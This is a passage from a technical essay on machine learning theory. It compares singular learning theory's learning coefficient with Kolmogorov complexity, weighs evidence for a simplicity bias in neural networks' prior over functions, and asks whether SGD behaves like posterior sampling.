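Within each model, copies with a higher λ-hat needed more intervals. Over selected ranges of training steps the relationship was almost a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98 (a value of 1 would be a perfect fit). The results for other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights were less tidy:

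- Setting the grid's range by the largest weight, instead of minimising the loss, gave the same trend but worse straight-line fits.
- Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations mostly gave the expected trend, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model went flat late in training.
- Random noise proportional to each weight did more damage when λ-hat was high, as expected. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
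- Removing random attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) gave curves too jagged for a comparison with λ-hat.

The straight lines are weaker evidence for the formula than they look, because λ-hat and the number of intervals needed both rose during training in almost every model. Plotting the number of intervals against the training step gave similar curves. Anything else that grew steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility, so the comparison can't show that degeneracy is the cause.

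The size of the effect doesn't match the formula either. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so raising λ by 100 in the 14-million-parameter model should require only 0.000007 more bits per weight. The number of intervals could change only in steps of two, and even going from 100 to 102 would add 0.03 bits per weight, far more than that. Part of the mismatch may come from the estimates of λ, which were in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues consider these values unrealistic. They also used a temperature other than the one the theory recommends, because sampling was otherwise unstable.

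The argument from cell volume also has a gap, because a square cell with the right volume may not fit inside a long, narrow valley. Suppose that K = w₁² and that w₂ has no effect, so λ = 1/2. An ideal code would use ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for w₁ and none for w₂. A grid with equal spacing in both directions has to be fine enough for w₁, so it uses ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each weight, twice the ideal total.

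The Pythia results therefore support a rough link between λ-hat and how much rounding a network can tolerate. They are not direct evidence about C(f), because a network with incompressible weights can still compute a function with a short program.

### Programs with misread instructions

A more direct comparison with program length needs a model whose parameters are programs. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) built one from Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of instructions. For each combination of current symbol and internal state, the table lists a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table.

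Clift and colleagues replaced each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. The universal machine draws a new entry from this distribution every time it consults the table, so it may misread an instruction once and read it correctly the next time. Ordinary programs are the special case with no chance of misreading. Because these programs now lie in a continuous space, each one that gives the right answers has a learning coefficient λ.

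Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, worked out how a program's structure affects this λ. Let w be the probability of misreading one entry. In their model both the data and the predictions include a small fixed chance of error, which makes the excess loss proportional to the square of the extra probability of a wrong answer. If only this entry can go wrong, there are three cases:

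- If the program never uses the entry, the loss doesn't change, and the entry adds nothing to λ.
- If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w. The loss is then proportional to w², and the entry adds 1/2.
- If the program always recovers from r misreadings but not from r + 1, the loss is proportional to w^(2(r+1)), and the entry adds 1/(2(r+1)).

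Short programs tend to have low λ because they leave more entries unused. In his replies to *Proof idea*, Murfet cites a theorem from the 2021 paper that bounds λ in terms of program length, so the lowest λ for a function is at most its Kolmogorov complexity, up to constants. This is only an upper bound, since error correction can make λ lower than expected from the number of entries used.

The two measures also use different units. With n = 50,000, an entry that adds 1/2 to λ adds 5.4 nats, or 7.8 bits, to the free energy. If the entry has only two possible values, specifying the correct one takes one bit. The remaining bits come from limiting the chance of misreading the entry to about 1/√n, or 0.4%, and this chance has no counterpart in an ordinary program.

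For several entries at once, let J be the set of misreadings that the model allows and d_J the number of them. Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program gives the right answer despite any r misreadings from this set, then

λ ≤ d_J / (2(r + 1)).

This bound applies to a restricted model in which every misreading outside J has probability zero. No program with more than one possible state can correct all misreadings, because no later step can fix a mistake in the final state.

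The worked example is detectA, a small machine that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. It has three symbols and two states, which gives 30 possible misreadings. The machine runs for two steps on each of the six strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. For 24 of the 30 misreadings, making it once never changes the answer. When the model allows only those 24, the bound is 24/4 = 6, compared with 24/2 = 12 for a program that corrects nothing.

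Murfet and Troiani do not extend the bound to all 30 misreadings, but it can be extended for this machine. Let the 24 harmless misreadings have probabilities up to about ε^(1/4) and the other six up to about ε^(1/2). A wrong answer then requires either one of those six or at least two misreadings, so its probability is at most of order ε^(1/2) and the excess loss is at most of order ε. These settings fill a volume of order ε^(24/4 + 6/2) = ε⁹, so λ is at most 9 in the full model, below the general limit of d/2 = 15.

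Error correction does not always lower λ, though. Suppose that a program runs a calculation three times from the same stored entry and takes a majority vote. Two misreadings of that entry are then necessary for a wrong answer, and the entry's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the program instead stores three copies and votes among those, an error still needs two misreadings, but there are now three probabilities to restrict. The excess loss is of the order of

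(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)²,

which gives λ = 3/4, more than for a single unprotected copy. (Both calculations assume that the voting itself never fails.) So the posterior would favour repeating a calculation over storing spare copies, even though repetition takes longer to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time altogether.

These values of λ depend on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of carrying out the steps. Any structure in the skipped part then has no effect on λ. A theorem limits how much C(f) can change from one universal machine to another, but Murfet and Troiani know of no counterpart for λ and are unsure what one would state.

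### Could a network match a universal machine?

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, studied the relationship starting from *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are programs and shorter ones have higher prior probability. Counting can produce this preference for shorter programs. Suppose that all strings of T bits are equally likely and that a machine stops reading once it reaches the end of a program. A program of length C leaves the remaining T − C bits free, so 2^(T−C) of the 2^T strings run it, which is a share of 2^(−C). The unread bits have the same role as weights that don't affect a network's output.

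Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar guarantee for networks. The learner predicts N yes-or-no labels one at a time and updates its posterior after each. Let w* be any reference setting of the weights, and let B be minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior share of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Then

learner's total expected loss ≤ total expected loss of w* + B + Nε,

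with all losses in bits. The proof is short. Settings in the matching region make up a share 2^(−B) of the prior, and each of them gives the observed labels a probability at most 2^(Nε) times smaller than w* does. If B is 1,000, ε is 0.01 and N is 100,000, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than w*, or 0.02 bits per label.

The inputs don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound still applies if a classifier of animal photographs sees only outdoor scenes at first and then only indoor ones. But it only limits the total loss, so the first indoor predictions can still be wrong. In the one-weight example, x⁴ was about 31 times as probable as the constant after 50,000 samples at 1 and −1. If the constant turned out to be right, learning this from new inputs would add about log₂ 32 = 5 bits to the total loss.

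B resembles the logarithm of the volume that defines λ, but B requires a match on every possible input, whereas λ depends on an average over the training distribution. Under B, x⁴ therefore loses its advantage in the one-weight machine, because a small change in w changes the output proportionally at inputs other than 1 and −1.

When w* gives the true label probabilities, the stricter test makes B at least as large as the corresponding number of bits for the average loss. Bushnaq guesses that B would tend to be smaller, but this seems to be a mistake. In an ordinary direction, log-probabilities change in proportion to the change in the weights, so halving ε adds one bit to B, compared with the half bit given by λ. With the best choice of ε, the bound for a regular model with d parameters grows like d log N, which is twice the (d/2) log N given by the exact theory.

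The bound alone doesn't connect B with program length, since it holds for a polynomial model as well as for a neural network. Bushnaq therefore states two conjectures. The first is that a learner whose hypotheses are programs with limited memory and running time can predict about as well as any network, with an added term for describing the architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate a network. The second is that a network can predict about as well as any such program, with an added term for building a universal machine out of weights. If both were true, switching from programs to networks would matter little more than switching programming languages.

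He thinks the second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because many can't simulate a universal machine. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can, within its memory limits, and at first he thought this would be enough. But while a Turing machine's unread bits can take any value, unused weights in his constructions could interfere with the calculation unless other weights suppressed them. This left the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. Adding a constant to the length would be harmless, but a factor of 2 would reduce a 100-bit program's guaranteed share of the prior from 2^(−100) to 2^(−200).

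Murfet had objected to the earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, on more general grounds. He argued that Kolmogorov complexity usually enters Bayesian theory through a deliberate choice of prior, and that in a continuous model the prior affects only the constant term of the free energy. Bushnaq answered that a uniform prior over weights would be enough if the network could store and run programs, because shorter programs would leave more weights free. They agreed that any such argument would give only an upper bound on λ, as for Turing machines, because a network might compute a function more easily than by simulating a universal machine.

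A later theorem does connect network weights with C(f), but it does so without λ. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited memory. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step. If all the non-zero weights have the smallest possible size, the theorem amounts to a count. As functions become more complex, the number of non-zero weights needed to compute f approaches

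C(f) / log₂ C(f).

The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information. If the limiting formula were accurate at this length, a function whose shortest program was a million bits long would need about 50,000 non-zero weights.

This result concerns only the smallest network that computes a function, so it helps explain why penalties on large weights favour short programs. It doesn't address the volume around that network, which determines λ. Musat also made a preliminary study of whole posteriors under common priors, such as a Gaussian, and concluded that they probably don't match Solomonoff's prior over functions. This counts against the second conjecture, though not decisively. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gets closer to C(f) by designing training objectives for transformers that provably approach the shortest description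 in the limit, but standard training doesn't use these objectives.

### Why λ log n is still not C(f)

The name in the two-part message describes a distribution that predicts new data almost as well as n samples allow, and a receiver who knows the architecture can reconstruct that distribution from the name. But the name can be long even when the true coefficients follow a simple pattern. For example, a linear regression with 100 coefficients has λ = 50, so with a million samples the part of the name that grows with n is 50 log₂ 1,000,000, or about 1,000 bits. That length is reasonable if the true coefficients are 100 arbitrary decimals. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/100, one line of code can generate them exactly, but λ is still 50 and the name is just as long.

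The name also gets longer without limit as data accumulate, because more samples justify more decimal places. It would take about 2,000 bits with a trillion samples. C(f) stays fixed for any function with a finite program, so λ log n eventually exceeds it.

The learning coefficient can also be small when Kolmogorov complexity is large. Suppose an architecture already contains a table g of a million random bits and computes f_w(x) = g(x) + w, with w as its only adjustable weight. The solution w = 0 has λ = 1/2, so with 50,000 samples, λ log n is only 7.8 bits. The shortest program for g has about a million bits, but the message doesn't need to include them because the receiver already has the table.

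Low λ therefore favours functions that are easy to specify *given the architecture*. This helps to explain simplicity bias only if the architecture makes functions with short programs easy to specify, as Bushnaq's second conjecture would require. We can test this without using λ by measuring the volume that each function occupies in weight space before training.

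## Is the bias already present in the prior over functions?

Researchers can test whether an architecture favours simple functions by looking at what an untrained network computes with random weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018) did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. This network can compute almost any of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions from seven bits to one.

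If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion random settings of the weights would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequent ones all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which follows Zipf's law. If the law held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. But only about the top ten orders of magnitude can be estimated from ten billion draws, so the rest of the range is extrapolated.

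Other weight distributions gave nearly the same result. A function's probability also fell as its shortest logical expression got longer. In a four-layer convolutional network, random weights tended to give simple labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where "simple" meant that few images lay close to a boundary between classes.

On this account, trained networks find simple functions because simple functions fill most of weight space before any data arrive. The account also needs SGD to choose functions roughly in proportion to this prior, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). Pakman and colleagues explain how such a prior leads to generalisation by imagining a learner that draws random weights until they fit the training data. If the true function has prior probability P, the learner draws it after about 1/P attempts on average, so it tries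 at most about 1/P wrong functions first. If each wrong function has a 50% chance of matching any given label, about log₂(1/P) labels are enough to rule them out, or about seven labels when P = 1%.

### The coding bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected to find a bias because of an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of program length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the prior probability of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

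The bound holds because a function with high probability has a short description. If each weight can take only finitely many values, as in a computer, each function f can have a binary name of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more probable functions have shorter names. A program that contains the architecture can compute all the probabilities, rebuild the list of names and find f from its name. C(f) is therefore at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of that program. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to the program's length.

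The bound is informative only if b is much smaller than the complexity of most functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider neural networks simple enough to meet this condition. That seems right for large networks, but a function of seven bits has only 128 one-bit outputs, so a program that lists them never needs to be much longer than 128 bits. In most languages, a program that simulates the network is probably longer than this, and the bound would then allow any probability up to 1. The seven-bit experiment is therefore better evidence for the bias than the theorem is.

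The bound also implies that probable functions are simple, but it allows simple functions to be very improbable. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks tend to give functions that are insensitive even to large changes in their inputs. Such functions are simple by many measures, but many other simple functions are more sensitive. For example, parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, takes one line of code, but changing any single input changes its output.

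A model can even satisfy the bound without any bias. One example is a polynomial model with seven input bits, each coded as +1 or −1. The model takes the product of the bits in each of their 128 subsets, with the empty product equal to 1, and adds these products together with independent Gaussian coefficients. It outputs 1 if the total is positive. The coefficients are continuous, and many settings of them give the same function. But the totals for the 128 possible inputs are independent of one another, so all 2^128 functions are equally likely. The bound still holds because C(f) is at most 128 bits plus a constant for every function. After training on 64 inputs, a Bayesian learner that uses this model predicts the outputs for the other 64 no better than chance.

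The coding argument also applies to the polynomial of degree 500,000 that Skalse contrasts with neural networks, because a short program can evaluate that polynomial. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. If there is a bias, the bound limits what form it can take.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a bias exists in one simple case, the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If a perceptron has seven binary inputs and its weights are independent and symmetric about zero, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. The same pattern appears with two binary inputs, which have four possible combinations. If both weights are positive, three combinations give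 1, and if both are negative, none does. If the signs differ, the count is two when the positive weight is larger in magnitude and one when the negative weight is. Each count has a probability of 1/4.

For a perceptron with seven input variables, the function that always outputs 0 has a prior probability of 1/128. The functions that output 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 possible input combinations also have a total probability of 1/128, but a great many functions share it. In a sampling experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units had a stronger bias than the perceptron.

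### Widening the weights

Finding simple functions in both random and trained networks doesn't show that the prior causes good generalisation, since another property of the networks could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution whose width σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. In a deep tanh network, different inputs become more alike from one layer to the next when σ_w is small, but even similar inputs soon lead to unrelated outputs when it is large, which physicists call the chaotic regime.

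They estimated each prior from 100 million random parameter settings. They trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points per target, until the networks made no training errors. At σ_w = 1, the prior was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At σ_w = 8, complex functions had most of the prior probability. The networks with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse on simple targets. Trained networks most often found a function simpler than the target at σ_w = 1 and a more complex one at σ_w = 8.

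The wide prior still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. About 2^C functions have complexity C. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aC), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)C). With a = 1, the total is the same at every level of complexity. A ratio of 10^25 spread over 128 bits corresponds to a of about 0.65, so every ten extra bits of complexity multiply the total by about 11.

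We can estimate how this difference affects the learner that draws random weights. It needs about log₂(1/P) labels to learn a function, so 64 labels are enough for functions with complexity up to about 57 bits when a = 1, but only about 26 bits when a = 0.65. This estimate ignores functions that are nearly right, but it explains how a network can have an enormous simplicity bias and still overfit.

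The same pattern appeared with images. Networks with layers of 200 tanh units were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Their test errors rose as the weight distribution got wider and the networks got deeper. For the digits, random networks with wider weight distributions also produced more complex labellings.

In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard proves that efficient learning requires a prior close to Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the learner underfits many targets. Zipf's law is nearly the same condition as a = 1. About 2^C functions are at least as simple as one with complexity C, so its rank is about 2^C and its probability under Zipf's law is about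 2^(−C).

Critics have objected that the experiment is too small and its notion of simplicity too narrow. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input setting extremely unrealistic. Mingard and colleagues replied that networks of infinite width gave similar results, and that even the small network could express all 2^128 functions and so could easily overfit. Another referee thought existing theory already explained generalisation in very wide networks. Mingard and colleagues responded in the revised paper that this theory shows how a network's bias must match its task, but does not explain why the two so often match.

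*Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that finding a bias that agrees with one compression algorithm can only begin to explain generalisation. That is a fair limit on what the experiment shows about real data, but the experiment does show that a weaker bias in the prior is associated with worse generalisation on simple targets.

### Which architectures have the bias

Yang and Salman (*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, 2019) had already shown that the bias is not universal. They repeated the seven-bit experiment with 10,000 random networks of each kind. With ReLU units, one function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. With erf units, which are S-shaped like tanh, and a weight variance of 4, no function came up twice. The erf result alone is weak evidence, since 10,000 draws would miss any function whose probability is well below 1 in 10,000.

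The analysis of infinitely wide networks is more conclusive. Any function of seven bits is a weighted sum of the 128 products described above, and a product of more inputs varies more rapidly. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the typical variation, so most random functions are almost constant. In an erf network with 32 layers, a weight variance of 4 and no bias terms, all products of an odd number of inputs have the same weight on average, and the others have zero weight. All odd functions, whose outputs flip when all the inputs flip, are then equally likely.

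Yang and Salman also prove that fully connected networks always keep a weak preference for simplicity. On average, a product of five inputs never has more weight than a product of three, and a product of four never has more than a product of two. The weights can be equal, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network with no useful bias.

ReLU networks keep their simplicity bias when the width of the weight distribution changes because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c therefore only rescales the output, and thresholding the output at zero gives the same function as before. This explains why Valle Pérez and colleagues saw so little effect from changing the width, and why Mingard and colleagues needed tanh units to weaken the simplicity bias.

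*Neural Redshift* (2024) compares more architectures and measures of simplicity. It finds that common architectures are biased toward low frequencies even without gradient descent, and concludes that the choice of activation function is critical. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) adds that other parts of the architecture can matter.

According to Mingard's thesis, the prior for networks with discrete weights exponentially favours functions with short logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, a list of AND conditions joined by OR. Each of these networks corresponds to such a formula. Parity of seven bits has low prior probability because its shortest formula lists all 64 inputs for which the answer is 1. A short program can also compute parity, but this doesn't raise its prior probability, because the network can't use that program.

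A more general reason for the bias is that a large network can contain a smaller one in many ways. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ReLU networks with width W and depth D. Their learner draws weights uniformly from a bounded range, subject only to fitting all n training examples within a small tolerance. If a smaller network with width w and depth d can compute the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most about

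wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants.

The factor wWD is the approximate number of constrained weights. Each layer has w needed units, and each of these has W incoming weights, which must be close to their required values or close to zero. The other units can have any incoming weights, because their connections to the needed units have weights near zero. In a network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 that contains a smaller network with w = 10, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are constrained.

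Madhow and Wang extend a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, which required weights from a discrete set. Their guarantee is still weak at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 3, seven inputs between −1 and 1, weights no larger than 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound gives no guarantee until the sample size n exceeds about seven million, even ignoring a constant that grows with the number of inputs. It also favours small networks rather than short programs. These aren't the same, although *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls them closely related because a small network can encode a small logic circuit.

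### Where prior mass enters the free energy

The argument about unused units closely resembles the earlier argument that tanh networks have a lower λ when the target needs few hidden units. In both, simple functions leave more weights free. But prior mass, the total prior probability of a region, contributes a constant term to the free energy, whereas λ is multiplied by log n. There are two reasons to think the bias in these experiments comes from the constant term.

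First, a classifier can have a strong bias even when λ is zero. Suppose we score the seven-bit network only by how many outputs it gets wrong. The network produces a real number, and a threshold turns it into 0 or 1. Unless the number is exactly at the threshold for some input, a small enough change in the weights leaves all 128 outputs unchanged. Each function therefore typically has a region of weight space with positive volume where the score is constant. If all inputs are equally likely, the volume of settings with excess error below ε stops shrinking once ε is below 1/128. It then scales as ε^0, so λ = 0 whichever function is true.

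Suppose the posterior keeps only settings that make no training errors. The free energy is then log(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues point out that the posterior odds between two functions that both fit the data equal their prior odds.

P(U) also limits the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem which implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the average error E of networks drawn from this posterior satisfies

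−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 18% for a target with a prior probability of 1%. For a target with a prior probability of 3 × 10^−14, roughly that of the simplest functions at σ_w = 8, the limit is 46%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Energy can still trade off against entropy without λ. If the posterior tolerates some errors and a simple function has a million times the prior probability of a better-fitting one, the simple function starts 13.8 nats ahead. If its loss is 0.01 nats higher per sample, the better-fitting function overtakes it at about n = 1,400. The simple function's entropy advantage is constant here instead of growing with log n.

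This argument depends on counting errors, but networks usually learn from log-probabilities. With noiseless labels, no setting of the weights gives the best log-probability, because a network can always improve its score by becoming more confident. With noisy labels, the network has to match 128 probabilities. λ is 64 wherever the weights can adjust all of these independently, regardless of which outputs are more often 1. Lower values require settings where the weights can't adjust them all independently, and simple functions may have more of those settings. The argument therefore shows that the experiments with random seven-bit functions measure prior mass and can't count as evidence for λ, but it doesn't show that λ is irrelevant to networks in general.

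The other argument concerns the width of the prior. Multiplying the prior density near a solution by a smooth positive factor changes volumes by at most a constant factor, so the exponent λ stays the same. (Jeffreys' prior changed λ in the earlier example only because it is zero at the degenerate point.) Increasing σ_w from 1 to 8 therefore leaves λ unchanged at every setting of the weights but greatly weakens the bias, so λ alone can't explain why the bias weakens.

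The step about λ is sound, but there are several possible objections to the conclusion:

- **Different solutions.** A wider prior can move the posterior towards solutions with larger weights, which may have different values of λ. The typical λ could then change, but only because the prior mass changed first.
- **Finite samples.** Tanh units with large weights are nearly flat almost everywhere, so a wide prior can change the *effective* λ at a given n. The argument applies only to the limiting λ.
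- **Training.** Changing σ_w also changes where SGD starts, which could affect what it finds. This can't explain the change in random networks, which had no training, but it could explain part of the change in test error.
- **Depth.** Yang and Salman's uniform prior needed many layers as well as wide weights, and adding layers changes the architecture. Only comparisons at a fixed depth support the argument.

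*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) rescaled the initial weights of a network with 100 hidden units by factors from 0.1 to 10. After training, the network still used only the one feature that could separate the classes with a single threshold, and ignored features that needed several. If the units are ReLU, rescaling the weights barely changes the prior over functions, so the prior account would predict this result too, although it seems to be a counterexample.

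In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse says that a learner's bias depends on its prior and its parameter–function map, and that the theory abstracts away from both. The prior-width argument shows that he is right about the prior, since λ is the same for any smooth, positive prior. But λ depends heavily on the map, as the polynomial and tanh examples showed. The prior-width argument leaves open whether λ adds to the bias at a fixed width.

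### Two kinds of entropy

"Entropy" refers to two different things in this debate.

| | Prior mass | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The volume of a solution's region before any data | How fast the volume near the solution shrinks as the tolerance falls |
| Term in the free energy | Constant | λ log n |
| Effect of a wider Gaussian prior | Can be very large | None |
| Value for a seven-bit classifier scored by errors | Differs enormously between functions | Zero for every function |

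Prior mass matters more when data are scarce. With 64 examples, a difference of 1 in λ contributes only 4.2 nats. If the narrow prior follows Zipf's law, increasing σ_w from 1 to 8 lowers the log prior probability of the simplest function by about 26 nats. Matching that effect would take a difference in λ of more than 6.

The distinction is less sharp when outputs are real numbers. No single function then has positive prior mass, so we measure the prior mass within some tolerance of it. The posterior sets that tolerance at about 1/n, and the remaining volume depends on both the region's initial size and how much it has shrunk. Pakman and colleagues' comparison with 30 images showed that prior mass explains only part of the bias even when data are scarce.

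## Do trained networks resemble samples from a posterior?

Prior mass and λ both describe a posterior, but engineers train networks with SGD. Either can explain the simplicity bias only if SGD ends in each kind of region about as often as posterior sampling would. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse says he isn't worried by the common objection that SGD differs from Bayesian sampling, because experiments have found the two to be quite similar. He co-authored one of the main experiments. Murfet replied that he probably sees the gap as bigger than Skalse does, and another commenter thought it mattered much more than many people realise.

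### Noise that would sample the posterior

One process does sample the posterior. In *Langevin dynamics*, the weights move downhill while random kicks push them about:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB, with U(w) = n L_n(w) − log φ(w).

Here φ is the prior density, and dB is Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and at every point. In the long run, the share of time the weights spend in any region equals that region's posterior probability, so the entropy argument applies unchanged. Levine notes that, in discrete steps with small batches, this process is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. Researchers use this process to estimate λ.

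The noise in ordinary SGD comes only from estimating each gradient on a small batch of data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics if the errors in these estimates were equally strong in every direction and had the same covariance everywhere, and their size would set the temperature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposes using the noise deliberately. With a constant learning rate (the size of each step), SGD moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and suitable settings make the distribution of these fluctuations approximate the posterior.

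We can work out the temperature for a single weight with loss ½hw². Let η be the learning rate, B the number of examples in a batch, and σ² the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²σ²/B. For small η, the variance of w settles at ησ²/(2Bh). At temperature T, a physical system with this energy would have variance T/h, so

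T = ησ²/(2B).

If the energy is the average loss, an ordinary posterior given n samples has temperature T = 1/n. SGD with ideal noise would therefore behave like a posterior given 2B/(ησ²) samples, regardless of the training set's size. For η = 0.1, B = 32 and σ² = 1, that is 640 samples.

This can change which phase is favoured. In the earlier example, the degenerate phase had a learning coefficient 3 lower than its rival and a loss 0.01 higher, and the posterior switched to the better-fitting phase at about 2,300 samples. With 50,000 samples, the degenerate phase's log posterior weight is more than 460 nats below its rival's. At an effective sample size of 640, it is 13 nats above. SGD with ideal noise would trade loss against degeneracy as the posterior does, but it would favour degeneracy much more than the real amount of data justifies.

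### Cooling and barriers

Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which lowers the temperature T. In the example, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the effective sample size to 6,400, where the better-fitting phase should dominate. But the network may not reach that phase in time, because the typical time to cross a barrier grows like exp(barrier height/T). A barrier of 0.01 in average loss multiplies the waiting time by about 600 when η is 0.1, but by more than 10²⁷ when η is 0.01. The network would then stay in whichever phase it occupied when the learning rate fell.

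Barriers would also keep true Langevin dynamics from moving between regions in practice. At the posterior's own temperature for 50,000 samples, the same barrier multiplies the waiting time by e^500. If training never crosses the barriers, the chance of ending in a given region depends on how likely the starting point is to lead there, and entropy can affect only where training settles within that region. An entropy argument about SGD therefore requires either low barriers or noise strong enough to cross them early in training.

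### Noise that varies with direction and position

Real gradient noise varies in strength by direction. When a model trained on log-probabilities matches the true distribution, the variance of the gradient in each direction equals the curvature h in that direction. Putting σ² = h into the formula above gives w a variance of η/(2B) in every direction under SGD. The posterior variance is instead 1/(nh), which is larger in directions with lower curvature.

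This changes which kind of degeneracy matters. The posterior adds the same excess loss, 1/(2n), for every ordinary direction, so λ depends on the number of these directions but not on their curvature. SGD adds ηh/(4B) for a direction with curvature h, so its total excess loss depends on the sum of the curvatures. Two minima with the same λ can therefore have very different excess losses under SGD.

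Noise that varies with position can change the relative probability of two regions even when their geometry is identical. For example, two valleys of the same shape and depth might lie on a line, separated by a barrier, with noise twice as strong in one as in the other. If the barrier's height is ten times the temperature of the quieter valley, that valley ends up with about 200 times as much probability as the other. This advantage of more than 5 nats does not come from a difference in volume.

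Sometimes this effect strengthens the pull of degenerate points. Suppose again that a model predicts a normal quantity with mean w² and unit variance, and that the true mean is zero. The gradient is proportional to w, so its noise disappears at the degenerate point w = 0. Near that point, each step multiplies w by about 1 + 2ηȳ, where ȳ is the average of a fresh batch. Repeated multiplication by random factors that average 1 shrinks a typical value, just as a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves a net loss of 1%. With η = 0.1 and B = 32, the typical size of w halves about every 1,100 steps. SGD therefore collapses onto the degenerate point, whereas under the posterior w remains spread over a range of order n^(−1/4).

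When a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise in SGD vanishes at every such solution. SGD therefore stops at the first one it reaches and doesn't explore the others. Which solution it reaches depends on the starting point and the path, so the volume around a solution can matter only by affecting that path.

### Starting from the prior

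Training can also sample a posterior when the updates contain no noise. One example is a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless data and a standard normal prior. The starting weights are drawn from the prior, and the model is trained by plain gradient descent on the squared error. Gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs and leaves the others at their random starting values. The trained weights are an exact draw from the posterior. All of the randomness comes from the starting weights, so runs that started at zero would all end at the same solution.

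This could make wide networks resemble a posterior, since during training they behave almost like models that are linear in their weights. But the resemblance would be poor evidence for the energy–entropy trade-off. A linear model with fixed inputs has the same λ at every solution, so no region of solutions is more degenerate than another. When experiments find that SGD resembles a posterior, we therefore need to check which posterior they used.

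### Counting functions on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their 2021 paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They labelled handwritten digits as even or odd, and used 10,000 for training and 100 for testing. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to the 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each from a million random starting points, and stopped each run as soon as it made no training errors. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a *Gaussian process*, which describes a Bayesian network of infinite width.

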